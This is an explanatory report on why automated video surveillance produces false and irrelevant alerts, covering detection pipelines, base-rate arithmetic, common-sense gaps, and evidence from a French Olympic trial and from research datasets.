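# False positives in automated video surveillance and the common-sense gaps behind them

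## How surveillance software turns video into an alert

Automated video surveillance uses software to watch camera feeds and notify a person when something may need attention. The industry usually calls it video analytics. According to *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, vendors already claimed that their products could detect loiterers, people going the wrong way or entering forbidden areas, and objects left behind or removed. Six years later, most commercial surveillance cameras had some form of video analytics built in, according to *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025).

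Surveillance software is appealing largely because staff can't watch every camera. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of an official committee that assessed a French trial of such software around the 2024 Olympic Games. The software analyzes the feeds and sends an operator an alert, a message that a defined event may be happening. Many alerts are wrong, and many of the correct ones concern events that don't matter.

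### From the camera to the operator

A fixed camera above a station concourse films a traveller who puts down a suitcase and walks off. The camera delivers the video as a series of still images, or frames. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, processes each frame and returns rectangles, each with a category such as "person" or "suitcase" and a confidence score. The detector can usually recognise only a fixed list of categories. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a small system that writes its alerts in sentences and whose detector has eighty categories. A person must also appear large enough in the picture to be detected. Axis, a camera maker, gives a minimum of 4 per cent of the image height for its software and recommends 8 per cent.

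To tell that a suitcase has stood still for a minute, the software has to link the suitcase in each frame with the suitcase in the one before. *Tetris* (2026), a paper on speeding up this work, describes the most widely used method, tracking by detection. The detector runs first, then a tracker links the rectangles in consecutive frames that probably belong to the same physical object and gives the chain one identifier. This chain, called a track, shows where the object was and when.

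NVIDIA documents a component that computes an object's speed, direction and trajectory from its track. The component registers when the object crosses a virtual tripwire or enters a zone, and generates an incident when the movement violates a rule that the customer has configured. Other systems compute a score, say 0.83 for "fight", and compare it with a threshold, the value above which the software raises an alert. Both approaches require someone to choose numbers. In the French trial, staff and suppliers drew detection zones ("polygons") on each camera's view and set the thresholds for them. One setting for crowd density required more than ten people in the zone, at more than five per square metre. Lowering a threshold produces more alerts but misses fewer events.

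A system may require a detection to cross the threshold more than once before it raises an alert. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) describe a system they built to detect faces, number plates, weapons, fire and violent actions. It raises an alarm only when a detection persists over several frames. It then suppresses repeats during a waiting period, which applies separately to each combination of camera, event type and subject. In the French trial, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used a similar delay of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same zone of the same camera.

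The alert that reaches the operator can contain very little information. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of a stamp with the camera's number, the date, the time and the words "crowd movement". The French systems did not outline the object or person that had set off the alert, so operators had to find it themselves. Some other products do, such as those from Axis, which can draw a rectangle around each detected object. The alert normally arrives in the video management software that the control room already uses. Milestone's *How line crossing analytics work in XProtect* describes how a line-crossing event from an Axis camera becomes available to XProtect's event server, so that operators can create rules and alarms from it.

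In the next step, human review, a person checks the alert before anyone acts. SNCF's operators opened the live video in their usual system and could also look through neighbouring cameras, including those without analytics. RATP's reviewers worked in a separate room. If an incident seemed possible after a first check, they contacted the security control room, which decided whether to send someone.

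### Four designs

Surveillance products differ most in how they define an event, and the oldest way is to write the definition by hand. Axis customers draw a line or an area on the picture, select people or vehicles, and choose which direction of crossing triggers an action. For loitering, a "time in area" rule triggers an action after a set number of seconds. In an example of an abandoned-object rule from the French report, the software raises an alert if nobody has been beside a suitcase for one minute. The underlying detector has learned from pictures, but a person has written the rule that defines the event, and anyone can read it and see why it fired. Such rules are in ordinary commercial use, and the Axis manual, in a copy from March 2026, describes a product on sale.

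A fight is much harder to define with lines and seconds, so developers train a classifier on short clips that people have labelled. Dumitru and Spînu trained a network called SlowFast, which has one branch for what is in the scene and another for fine movement, to sort clips into "normal", "fight" and "vandalism". Public collections held little vandalism, so they assembled 614 clips and checked them by hand. The network classified 94.33 per cent of the validation clips correctly. This figure does not measure the proportion of alerts that would be correct on a live camera, where nearly everything is normal. The suppliers in the French trial also trained their software on labelled clips, but it did not keep learning from the cameras it served after delivery. Zones and thresholds were then applied to the trained software's output, so rules and trained classifiers overlap in practice.

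Some commercial products recognise actions, though their legal status is somewhat uncertain. The French company Veesion markets a system that detects suspicious gestures. An official letter found the system non-compliant with French law as it then stood, and a judge saw no serious doubt about the letter's legality. Antwerp's police announced cameras for 2025 that would automatically recognise violent behaviour.

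Anomaly detection does not need examples of the bad event, so developers do not have to collect clips of rare crimes. They train a model on hours of ordinary footage, and the model then scores new footage by how far it departs from the patterns in the old. In a car park where the training footage contains only people walking to their cars, someone running between the rows would get a high score, whether they were a thief or a parent late for school. There is less evidence that commercial products use this method. Dumitru and Spînu list "unusual-behavior detection" among the functions of Verkada, an American camera company, but they do not describe how it works, and the name does not establish which method it uses.

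The newest design uses a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The operator writes a sentence instead of drawing a line. Stanley gives the example "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" and, with some alarm, a request for an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously", which leaves the definition of suspicious behavior entirely to the model. For example, *VESSI* (2026), a research system, samples frames from a recorded video at regular intervals and asks the model set questions about each one. It keeps the "yes" answers whose confidence passes a threshold and saves those frames with a link to the original footage for an officer to review.

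Companies were selling this design by early 2026. In January, Motorola Solutions (2026) presented a product that lets security teams write their own alerts, such as "blocked fire exit". In February, Verkada (2026) announced a feature that uses large vision, audio and language models to detect behaviour such as loitering and warns the person on the spot before it raises an alarm. A hybrid described by NVIDIA is also available. In it, a conventional tracking system triggers a vision-language model, which verifies the alert before it reaches the operator. These accounts come from the sellers, so they are evidence that the products exist but not of how well they work. The French trial used no vision-language models, though its evaluators noted that new tools seemed to be moving towards them.

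### Counting right and wrong alerts

Whatever the software's design, each case it processes has one of four outcomes. In software that detects abandoned objects, an alert is a true positive if there is an abandoned object and a false positive if there isn't. If the software raises no alert, the outcome is a false negative, or missed event, when there is an abandoned object and a true negative when there isn't.

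The following counts are invented. They describe a month in which 10,040 objects stood on the floor of a concourse, 40 of them abandoned.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Not abandoned | 120 (false positives) | 9,880 (true negatives) | 10,000 |
| Total | 150 | 9,890 | 10,040 |

Precision is the fraction of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 150, or 20 per cent. The false-alert share is the remaining 120 of 150, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless cases that set off an alert, here 120 of 10,000, or 1.2 per cent. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise that the software is wrong about only one harmless bag in a hundred or so, even though four in five of its alerts are false. The two figures differ so much because harmless objects outnumber abandoned ones by 250 to one.

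Official reports often call the share of alerts that are false a "rate", so the reader has to check the denominator. The Comité d'évaluation writes of a "taux", or rate, of false positives, but its percentages are shares of alerts. Its figure of 62 per cent for objects left in SNCF stations during the Olympics means that 168 of 270 alerts were false. The false-positive rate in the strict sense is the share of harmless luggage in those stations that caused an alert, which cannot be calculated because nobody counted the harmless luggage.

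### Correct alerts that nobody needs

The table is valid only if everyone agrees on what counts as the event. Such agreement proved difficult in the French trial, where the Comité d'évaluation distinguished two kinds of alert that operators had been calling false positives. A "technical" false positive is a mistake by the software, such as an alert for a person on the tracks when the person is on the platform. An "operational" false positive matches the software's settings but is of no interest to the operator, such as an alert for a worker who has permission to be on the tracks. "Irrelevant alert" is a clearer name for this second kind, because the detection is correct.

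Irrelevant alerts count as true positives in a table like the one above, so a system can have high precision and still waste most of its operators' time. Each operator in the trial also had to work out its own criteria for relevance, which is a reason to compare their figures cautiously. SNCF, for example, went by the contents of the object. A bucket, a broom or a cleaning machine was not relevant, because anyone can see what is in it or that it holds nothing. A suitcase or an opaque rubbish bag might be relevant, and so might a gas cylinder, which is dangerous in itself.

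Some alerts cannot be clearly classified as correct or false. If the owner of a suitcase is standing next to it but just outside the picture, the suitcase is not abandoned, so the alert looks false. But the footage does show a suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute. The committee accepted that the detection could count as correct, and saw no harm in an alert that led an operator to check.

A person who sees a bucket and a mop in a station corridor can dismiss them at a glance, assuming that a cleaner will be back shortly. This takes common-sense knowledge, the everyday knowledge of objects, places, people and purposes that observers use without being told. A rule that checks only whether an object has had empty space around it for sixty seconds uses none of this knowledge.

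### Missed events

Each false positive appears on somebody's screen, but a missed event leaves no trace in the software's log. To count missed events, the Comité d'évaluation points out, people would have to watch all the footage and compare what they saw with what the software reported, which is the work the software is meant to save. Watching a sample would take less work. The committee asked for this several times, but only some of the operators did it, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on purpose, and see whether an alert followed.

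SNCF searched the incident reports sent to its command post for events that the software should have detected, and found none for the cameras and periods in question. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bag that nobody reported would not be in those files either. Without a record of missed events, it is harder to choose an alert threshold. Operators who raise the threshold to reduce false alerts can see the number of alerts fall, but they have no count of the real events that the software misses as a result.

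Missed detections can be fairly easy to check for when the event is rare and the place is closed to the public. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols entering a monitored area. The police did not check whether it had missed any other patrols until the committee asked. They then found that no others had entered the area that day.

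## Why false alerts are expected in theory

Before any cameras are installed, it is possible to estimate how many of a system's alerts will be false from the base rate (how often the event occurs among everything the cameras see), the software's detection rate and its false-positive rate. Stanley wrote in 2019 that vendors and academics often claim success rates above 90 per cent. He added that where cameras monitor thousands of people, an error rate of even 1 or 2 per cent can be too high for the system to work.

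### The arithmetic of rare events

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about conditional probability. For alerts it reads:

P(event | alert) = P(alert | event) × P(event) ÷ [P(alert | event) × P(event) + P(alert | no event) × P(no event)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the precision. On the right, P(alert | event) is the detection rate, P(event) is the base rate and P(alert | no event) is the false-positive rate.

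In a hypothetical station, 100,000 people pass through in a day and 10 of them are involved in a real event. The software detects 90 per cent of real events and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It therefore raises 9 correct alerts, and about 1,000 false ones from the other 99,990 people. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9 per cent. If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent without losing any detections, about 100 false alerts remain and precision rises to only about 8 per cent.

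The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by is involved in an event are about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 90, so the odds rise to about 90 to 10,000. For an alert to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000. With 90 per cent detection, the system could then raise only one false alert for every 11,000 or so harmless people.

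Overall accuracy does not show what share of alerts are false. The software in the example classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 99.99 per cent correctly.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is an early account of why many automated alarms are false when the events they are meant to detect are rare. It deals with attacks on computers. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common something is when they judge what a positive result means. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms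 would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2 per cent at 1 in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent had much less effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66 to 58 per cent at the lower false-positive rate. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise an attack. He acknowledged that his frequencies were subjective, and they don't carry over to cameras, but the same reasoning applies.

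Applying it to video requires deciding what counts as a case, which in the example above was a person. Software that scores every frame of a 25-frame-per-second feed makes 2.16 million classifications per camera per day, so an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 22 false detections daily from one camera. Consecutive frames look alike, so these errors would tend to cluster, and a waiting period between alerts would merge many of them.

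Extra rules also add false alerts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyses systems that screen people by data such as places visited and purchases made. In its example, a system checks 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person matches five on average, and in a city of a million innocent people, about 226 would be flagged. Any 15 matches are enough, which makes a flag far more likely than a match on 15 indicators named in advance, whose chance is about 3 in 10^35. The calculation treats matches as independent and concerns databases rather than video, but a passer-by in a station with many cameras and rules also has many chances to set off a false alert. If each of 20 rules had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless person, and their errors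 were independent, about 18 per cent of harmless people would trigger at least one.

Low-precision software can still be useful. In the station example, an alert raises the chance of a real event from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. An operator who checks all 1,009 alerts finds nine of the ten events without having to watch the other 98,991 people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes, how much harm a missed event causes, and what happens to the 1,000 people who are wrongly flagged.

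Institutions that authorise surveillance do not always consider these numbers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the Court of Justice of the European Union for failing to address the base-rate fallacy when it ruled on the automated screening of airline passenger records. The paper also suggests that one could read the EU's AI Act as requiring producers to warn customers that a low base rate leads to large numbers of false positives.

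### What a higher threshold gains and costs

An operator who gets too many false alerts can easily raise the threshold. But some real events score lower than some harmless ones, so the higher threshold excludes those real events too. The table continues the station example with invented figures for three settings of the same software.

| Threshold | Real events detected | Real events missed | False alerts | Precision |
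|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 100 | 6.5% |
| High | 4 | 6 | 10 | 29% |

The high setting has by far the best precision but misses most of the events. One way to choose between settings is to compare how many false alerts come with each additional detection. Going from high to medium finds three more events but adds 90 false alerts, or 30 per event. Going from medium to low finds two more events but adds 900 false alerts, or 450 per event. If a check takes a minute, staff would spend seven and a half hours checking false alerts for each of those last two events. A station that fears a bomb might well accept this, but a shopping centre looking for litter would not.

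An ROC curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Axelsson points out that every detector's curve includes two useless settings, one that flags everything, with a detection rate and a false-positive rate of 100 per cent, and one that flags nothing. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. The improvement described earlier, from a 1 per cent to a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate with no loss of detection, requires a better curve, and therefore better software or better pictures.

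Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so an operator can't use it alone to work out what share of alerts will be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting rare violence, finds that the major studies validating risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial typically report AUC and rarely report precision at the threshold in use.

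A second check can also reduce false alerts if its errors are independent of the original software's. Suppose another model with 90 per cent detection and a 1 per cent false-positive rate reviews the 1,009 alerts from the low setting. About 8 correct alerts and 10 false ones would remain, and precision would rise to about 45 per cent. However, two models that work from the same picture are likely to share some mistakes, such as identifying a reflection as a person, and the second check would not remove those.

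### From behaviour to intent

The calculation so far assumes an event that a camera could record. But operators often want to know what somebody intends to do, and software can only measure where people are, how they move and for how long.

If 1,000 people linger among the cars in a parking garage in one month and two of them mean to steal something, software that detects lingering perfectly will raise 1,000 alerts. Of these, 998 will concern people who are waiting for a friend, finishing a phone call or searching for their own car. A sharper camera would not change that number, because the software already makes no mistakes in detecting lingering. The 998 alerts are false positives if the seller promised to detect thieves, but correct and irrelevant if the customer asked for lingering to be detected.

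Under Bayes' rule, a movement is evidence of an intention only to the extent that people with that intention make the movement more often than everyone else. Trying the door handles of eight cars in a row is strong evidence of an intention to steal, while standing still beside a car is hardly evidence at all, because thieves and drivers both do it. Many of the events on vendors' lists, such as loitering and running, are among the least informative. Stanley mentions a company that claimed to identify shoplifters before they stole anything, partly from fidgeting and restlessness, which are also common in bored teenagers.

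Stanley goes further, claiming that computers will never be able to read minds through video cameras. He cites the failure of the polygraph and a review of over a thousand papers commissioned by the Association for Psychological Science. The review found no scientific support for the assumption that observers can readily infer emotions from facial movements. This is good evidence against the idea that software can detect anger or "malintent" in a face, but weaker evidence about whole sequences of action, which the review did not cover. People often infer intentions correctly from such sequences, but they draw on much more than the movements themselves.

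Anomaly detection software looks for unusual events, so nobody has to specify what a thief looks like, but an unusual event may not be dangerous. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that in tests of such software, an anomaly is whatever occurs in the test footage and is missing from the training footage. In one of its examples, the training video shows two people walking side by side but never holding hands. It is then unclear whether a couple holding hands should count as an anomaly, although nobody would call them a threat.

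Most unusual events are harmless because there are so many ways to be unusual. A man carries a door through a station, a school party arrives in costume, or somebody kneels to photograph the ceiling. Any one event like these may happen only once a year, but together they happen all the time and easily outnumber crimes. Training footage can never contain all of them. Stanley adds that a self-taught system might flag a Black man entering a very white suburb because the pattern of pixels is unusual for that place, even though nobody programmed it to.

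The software can also misjudge what is unusual by ignoring context. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) describes this error mathematically. Most anomaly detectors learn p(x), the probability of an observation x averaged over all contexts, when they need p(x | c), its probability in the present context c, such as the hour or the purpose of the room. For example, a floor-polishing machine that works for one hour a week appears in only 0.6 per cent of a camera's footage, so a detector that uses the average treats it as rare even at the hour when it is certain to be there. Averaging can also cause the opposite mistake, which is worse. People are common in a museum gallery during the day, so a detector that averages over day and night may give a low anomaly score to an intruder at three in the morning.

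Wilkinghoff and colleagues use the example of a museum to show that what counts as normal depends heavily on context. At night, a staff member on patrol is normal but an unknown person is not. During opening hours, a visitor may kneel, but a guard who kneels is suspicious. Their position paper proposes building detectors that infer the context and judge each observation against it. It leaves open the difficulty that some of the context, such as whether a person has permission to be there, is not directly observable.

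Developers can instead train the software on examples of bad events. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018) used this approach because detectors trained only on normal footage produced many false alarms when normal behaviour varied. It introduced a collection of 1,900 videos covering 13 kinds of anomalous event as well as normal activity. Such training helps the software ignore harmless oddities, but the meaning of an act still depends on where it happens. *CueBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret unusual events, separates "absolute" anomalies such as brawls and theft from "conditional" ones such as smoking, fishing or riding a motorcycle, which are abnormal only in some settings. Even the absolute category depends on someone having already interpreted the scene, since a person who takes a bag from a bench makes the same movements whether or not the bag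 is theirs.

### Three causes of a bad alert

The base rate determines how much harmless activity the software must process, but it doesn't explain why a particular harmless scene sets off an alert. These false alerts have three main causes, and each needs a different fix.

A perception error occurs when the software misidentifies what is in the picture, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026), a paper on video anomaly detection, lists harmless scenes that resemble hazards. Fog, steam, stage smoke or cooking exhaust can look like smoke from a fire, and a shadow or a shaking camera can look like a collision. More light, higher resolution or a cleaner lens would prevent many of these errors, as would training the software on more examples of the look-alikes.

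When the software identifies everything in a scene correctly but still misinterprets it, the cause is missing common-sense knowledge. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* also lists such scenes, including workers repairing machinery under controlled conditions. A better picture would not help, because the workers and machinery are already clearly visible. The software needs to recognize repair work and treat it as ordinary.

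Some false alerts occur because the footage lacks the information needed to tell whether there is a threat. A man in a plain coat at a side door at midnight may be an employee or a burglar, and even an observer with good common sense could not tell which from the footage. Telling them apart requires another source of information, such as a neighbouring camera, a staff rota, a badge reader or a guard who asks him.

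One can diagnose a false alert by showing the clip to an ordinary person. If the person also misidentifies the object, and a clearer picture would correct the mistake, the problem is perception. If the person understands the scene at once, and the software had labelled all the objects correctly, the software lacked common sense. If the person says "it depends who he is", the clip doesn't contain the information needed to decide. The test is not always conclusive. People use common sense to perceive, as when they recognise the back of a chair behind a table because chairs stand around tables, so a model with more knowledge would also make fewer perception errors. Local knowledge falls between common sense and missing information. It is common sense that stations have cleaners, but somebody has to tell the software that this station's cleaner comes at six on Tuesdays.

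Extra information can also do harm. Stanley imagines a system that identifies people by name and looks up their records. If a man walked unsteadily, his records would show that he has a disability, so the system would not raise a false alert for drunkenness. The same system might send a guard after a well-dressed customer in a jewellery shop because her recorded income is below the poverty line.

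### What common sense consists of

Common-sense knowledge covers so much that it helps to divide it by what an observer of surveillance video would use it for.

Part of common sense is knowing what objects are for. A ladder against a wall suggests a burglary much less when there is a bucket of soapy water beside it. Stanley suggests that software might flag anyone with a guitar case because the case could conceal a weapon. An observer who knows that guitar cases usually hold guitars, and that there is a concert hall across the road, would not be suspicious.

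People also know who is with whom and what belongs to whom. They assume that a pushchair belongs to the adult beside it, that a child running from a laughing parent is playing, and that a traveller probably owns the suitcase two metres away if it matches the bag on their shoulder. Distance alone is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because strangers stand close together in queues and families spread out.

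What counts as normal also depends on the place and the hour. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) notes that punching is ordinary in a boxing gym, and *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about shooting in a gun club. Stanley contrasts a shirtless man in a convenience store at the beach with one in a city office building. A hundred people running through a station may be fleeing something, or they may be trying to catch the last train, which leaves in two minutes.

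Observers also rely on knowledge of how bodies and objects behave in space. A person who walks behind a pillar still exists, and whoever comes out the other side in the same red coat is almost certainly the same person. A tracker that lacks this knowledge may start a new track when the person reappears, so the owner of a suitcase seems to have vanished. A suitcase can't move by itself, so if it has moved, somebody moved it. A face on a poster can't walk away, and a figure in a shop window may be the reflection of someone already counted.

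Developers find common-sense knowledge hard to supply, partly because people seldom write down what everyone knows. The conclusions it supports are also only probable. A bucket of soapy water near a ladder makes a window cleaner likely, but a burglar could have brought the bucket. An observer must be ready to abandon the innocent explanation when something contradicts it, and a fixed rule such as "ignore ladders near buckets" doesn't allow for that.

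### When narrow rules avoid the problem

A simple rule in the right place can avoid much of this difficulty. In a post on behavioural recognition, the ACLU, which published Stanley's reports, saw no problem with a camera at a nuclear power plant that sounds an alarm when someone walks into a restricted area. It found using a camera to pick out "suspicious" activity on a busy subway platform much more problematic. The post was about civil liberties, but the contrast also applies to false alerts.

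In a fenced yard that nobody may enter at night, intruders might enter ten times a year, while 1,000 harmless things, such as foxes, blown plastic and shadows from headlights, cross the camera's view. Software with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate as in the station would raise 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones. Its precision would be about 47 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent, because the yard has a hundredth as many harmless cases for the same number of real ones.

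The rule also makes most of the missing knowledge unnecessary. Because nobody is allowed in the yard, the software only has to detect a person, not infer what they intend. Whoever set the schedule has already accounted for what is normal at that hour. The remaining problem is mostly perception, which better lighting and training can improve.

This works only as long as harmless people stay out of the yard. A guard who crosses it once a night would set off about 330 correct but irrelevant alerts a year at the same detection rate, unless the system can check the patrol schedule. If the gate is left open and neighbours start using the yard as a short cut, or if someone draws the detection zone to include a strip of public pavement, the harmless cases return and precision falls again. Perception errors must also stay rare despite darkness, rain and insects on the lens. And the method requires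 a place where presence alone is forbidden, so it offers little help against pickpockets on a crowded platform.

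## Parking garages: what tests on recorded video show

A woman walks through a parking garage, looks into several cars, tries the handle of one, finds it locked and turns back. She could be a thief looking for an unlocked car, a driver who has forgotten where she parked, or an attendant checking that customers have locked their cars. A camera would record much the same movements in all three cases.

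This scene is invented, but Motor1's *Man Waits For Fiance In 7-Eleven Parking Lot* describes a similar incident reported in Chicago. A man said he was waiting outside a shop while his fiancée bought a drink when a camera tower played a message telling him not to loiter. He wrote that the tower had been silent for five minutes, until he sat down. LiveView Technologies (LVT), which makes such towers, told Motor1 that its systems look for behaviour such as "pacing between parked cars" and for people who stay past a time limit. Its customers choose the behaviours and limits. If a timer set off the message, the software correctly detected that the man had lingered, and the alert was irrelevant rather than false. However, the evidence is limited to the man's account and a 13-second clip, and LVT says people can also operate its towers, so a person may have triggered the warning.

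LVT's product page *Smarter Security Starts with Agentic AI* advertises detections that assess context as well as behaviour. In Chicago, the relevant context was a woman inside the shop. *How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming Parking Security*, an article in the trade magazine Parking Today, claims that AI can identify loitering, following and "testing door handles" before a crime occurs. It also claims that AI can detect people who pace near ledges and may be at risk of suicide. Someone pacing in a garage could therefore be planning a theft, considering suicide or looking for their car. The claims from LVT and Parking Today are promotional rather than measured results.

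### What a person would look for

A guard who noticed the woman on a screen would look for other clues to what she was doing.

| Clue | What it suggests | Can one fixed camera record it? |
|---|---|---|
| She presses a key fob | She is a driver | The fob, hardly; a car's lights flashing in reply, yes |
| She holds a parking ticket | She is a driver about to leave | Rarely |
| The cars she stops at are all the same model | She is looking for her own | Yes |
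| She wears a uniform | She is an attendant | Usually |
| She drove in two hours ago | She is probably a driver | No, unless the system links it to the entrance camera |
| She tries cars that look nothing alike | She is a thief or an attendant | Yes, if the tracker does not lose her |

Whether a camera can resolve an object depends largely on how many pixels the object covers. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of the garage at the woman's distance, so each metre spans 96 pixels. She is about 160 pixels tall, and a car seen from the side is more than 400 pixels long, enough to recognise its colour and probably its model. A key fob four centimetres long spans about four pixels, and a parking ticket about eight.

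Some of the visible clues need common sense to interpret. If a woman stops only at grey hatchbacks, she is probably looking for her own grey hatchback. Software that recognises car models could record the similarity, but it would also need the knowledge that people mistake other cars for their own.

### One thief in 5,000 visitors

Even a rule that separates thieves from drivers fairly well will mostly flag drivers. Suppose 1 visitor in 5,000 is a thief, 60 per cent of thieves look into several cars and try a handle, and 1 per cent of other visitors do the same. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of theft before the alert are 1 to 4,999. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 1, or 60, so after the alert:

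odds of theft = (1 ÷ 4,999) × 60 = 60 ÷ 4,999, or about 1 to 83

The probability that the flagged person is a thief is 60 ÷ 5,059, or about 1.2 per cent. With these invented numbers, a garage with 1,000 visitors a day would have about ten alerts a day for innocent people and one for a thief about every eight days. If the share of thieves rose to 1 in 500 late at night and nothing else changed, about 11 per cent of alerts would be for a thief.

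Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alerts. Suppose the software raises an alert only when the person goes on to try a second car that looks nothing like the first. Half of the thieves who have got this far do so, but only 1 in 100 of the other people do. This multiplies the odds of theft by another 50, to 3,000 to 4,999, and raises the probability to about 38 per cent. False alerts fall to about one every ten days. However, the software now detects only 30 per cent of thieves, and it detects them later, when they may already be inside a car. Stanley quotes researchers who want software to predict a theft as early as possible, because an alert after the objects have gone may be of little use. But an earlier alert is based on less evidence for distinguishing a thief from a driver.

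### Footage labelled by movement

To replace the invented percentages with measured ones, researchers would need footage of thieves and of many more ordinary drivers, labeled with what each person was doing there. Two large collections of surveillance video, VIRAT and MEVA, include suitable settings but lack these labels.

The VIRAT video dataset includes footage of parking lots. *TRECVID 2020* (2021), an overview of video tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the dataset as outdoor footage from several American sites in which many ordinary people perform the recorded activities. NIST's test covered 35 activities in four groups: people acting alone or together, people using objects, vehicles moving or stopping, and people interacting with vehicles or buildings.

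MEVA is larger and more artificial. The company Kitware filmed it at the Muscatatuck Urban Training Center for a US intelligence research programme, according to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023). More than 100 actors took part, following scripts for only some activities, and the cameras were often far away. *Temporally Consistent Dynamic Scene Graphs* (2024) puts the total at over 9,300 hours of video from 38 cameras. Of these, 144 hours have labels for 37 types of activity, and *MEVA* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, says the labelled activities include both naturally occurring and scripted ones.

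The labels describe movements and interactions rather than intentions. MEVA, for example, has a label for "vehicle reverses". If the woman in the garage appeared in such a collection, an annotator would record the same interaction between a person and a vehicle whether she was stealing a car or looking for her own.

NIST has used both collections in its ActEV (Activities in Extended Video) tests. The tests measure the share of activities the software misses at a fixed level of false alarms, so developers can't improve their results by lowering the threshold. This is more useful to an operator than overall accuracy, but the chosen level matters as much as the result. If a test allowed one false alarm every ten minutes for each type of activity, a single camera could produce 144 a day per type, or about 5,000 a day for 35 types. The tests count an alert as false only if the reported movement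 did not occur, so an alert about a driver at the wrong car would count as correct.

For the MEVA tests, the organisers also supplied a map and a three-dimensional model of the site, since security staff normally know the place they protect. A garage owner could likewise give the software the locations of the exits and payment machines. This would supply some of the local knowledge missing from the video, but not who owns which car.

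Labelling errors can also affect what software learns about a sequence of actions. *Temporally Consistent Dynamic Scene Graphs* reports that MEVA's annotations often gave the same person several identifiers within one video. The researchers relabelled 188 videos to correct this. In a garage, such errors could make one person who looks into five cars appear as five people who each look into one. This would hide both the suspicious pattern and the evidence that all five cars were the same model.

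### Crime videos from the internet

*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* introduced UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 videos with labels for crimes including burglary, robbery, stealing and vandalism. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years*, a 2024 survey of the field, calls the collection widely used. To find the videos, ten annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak for each type of event in several languages. They rejected pranks, edited videos, news reports and anything filmed with a hand-held camera.

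They also rejected videos in which the event was not clear, so a scene like the one beside the grey hatchback would have been unlikely to be included as a crime. It would probably be rare among the normal videos too, because people are much more likely to upload footage of a theft than of someone looking for a car. A test with few innocent scenes that resemble crimes will make a detector look better than it would in a garage.

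The detector in the 2018 paper divides each video into 32 segments and scores each one. Annotators labelled whole training videos as normal or anomalous, without marking when each crime occurred. Training compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one, and adjusts the network so that the segment from the anomalous video scores higher. The top segment of a normal video is the harmless moment that the network rates as most like a crime, so training directly targets the cases most likely to cause false alerts.

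On normal test videos, with a threshold of 50 per cent, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 1.9 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for an earlier network trained only on normal footage. However, the paper does not state whether the 1.9 per cent refers to segments, frames or whole videos, and the number of alerts per day depends heavily on which it is.

The average video in the collection has 7,247 frames, or about 242 seconds at 30 frames per second, so an average segment lasts 7.5 seconds. The conversion below assumes that the camera runs all day, that nearly everything it films is normal, that its footage resembles the test videos, and that each false detection produces a separate alert.

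| What the 1.9 per cent refers to | Cases per camera per day | False alerts per camera per day |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of 7.5 seconds | 11,440 | about 217 |
| Whole videos of 242 seconds | 358 | about 7 |

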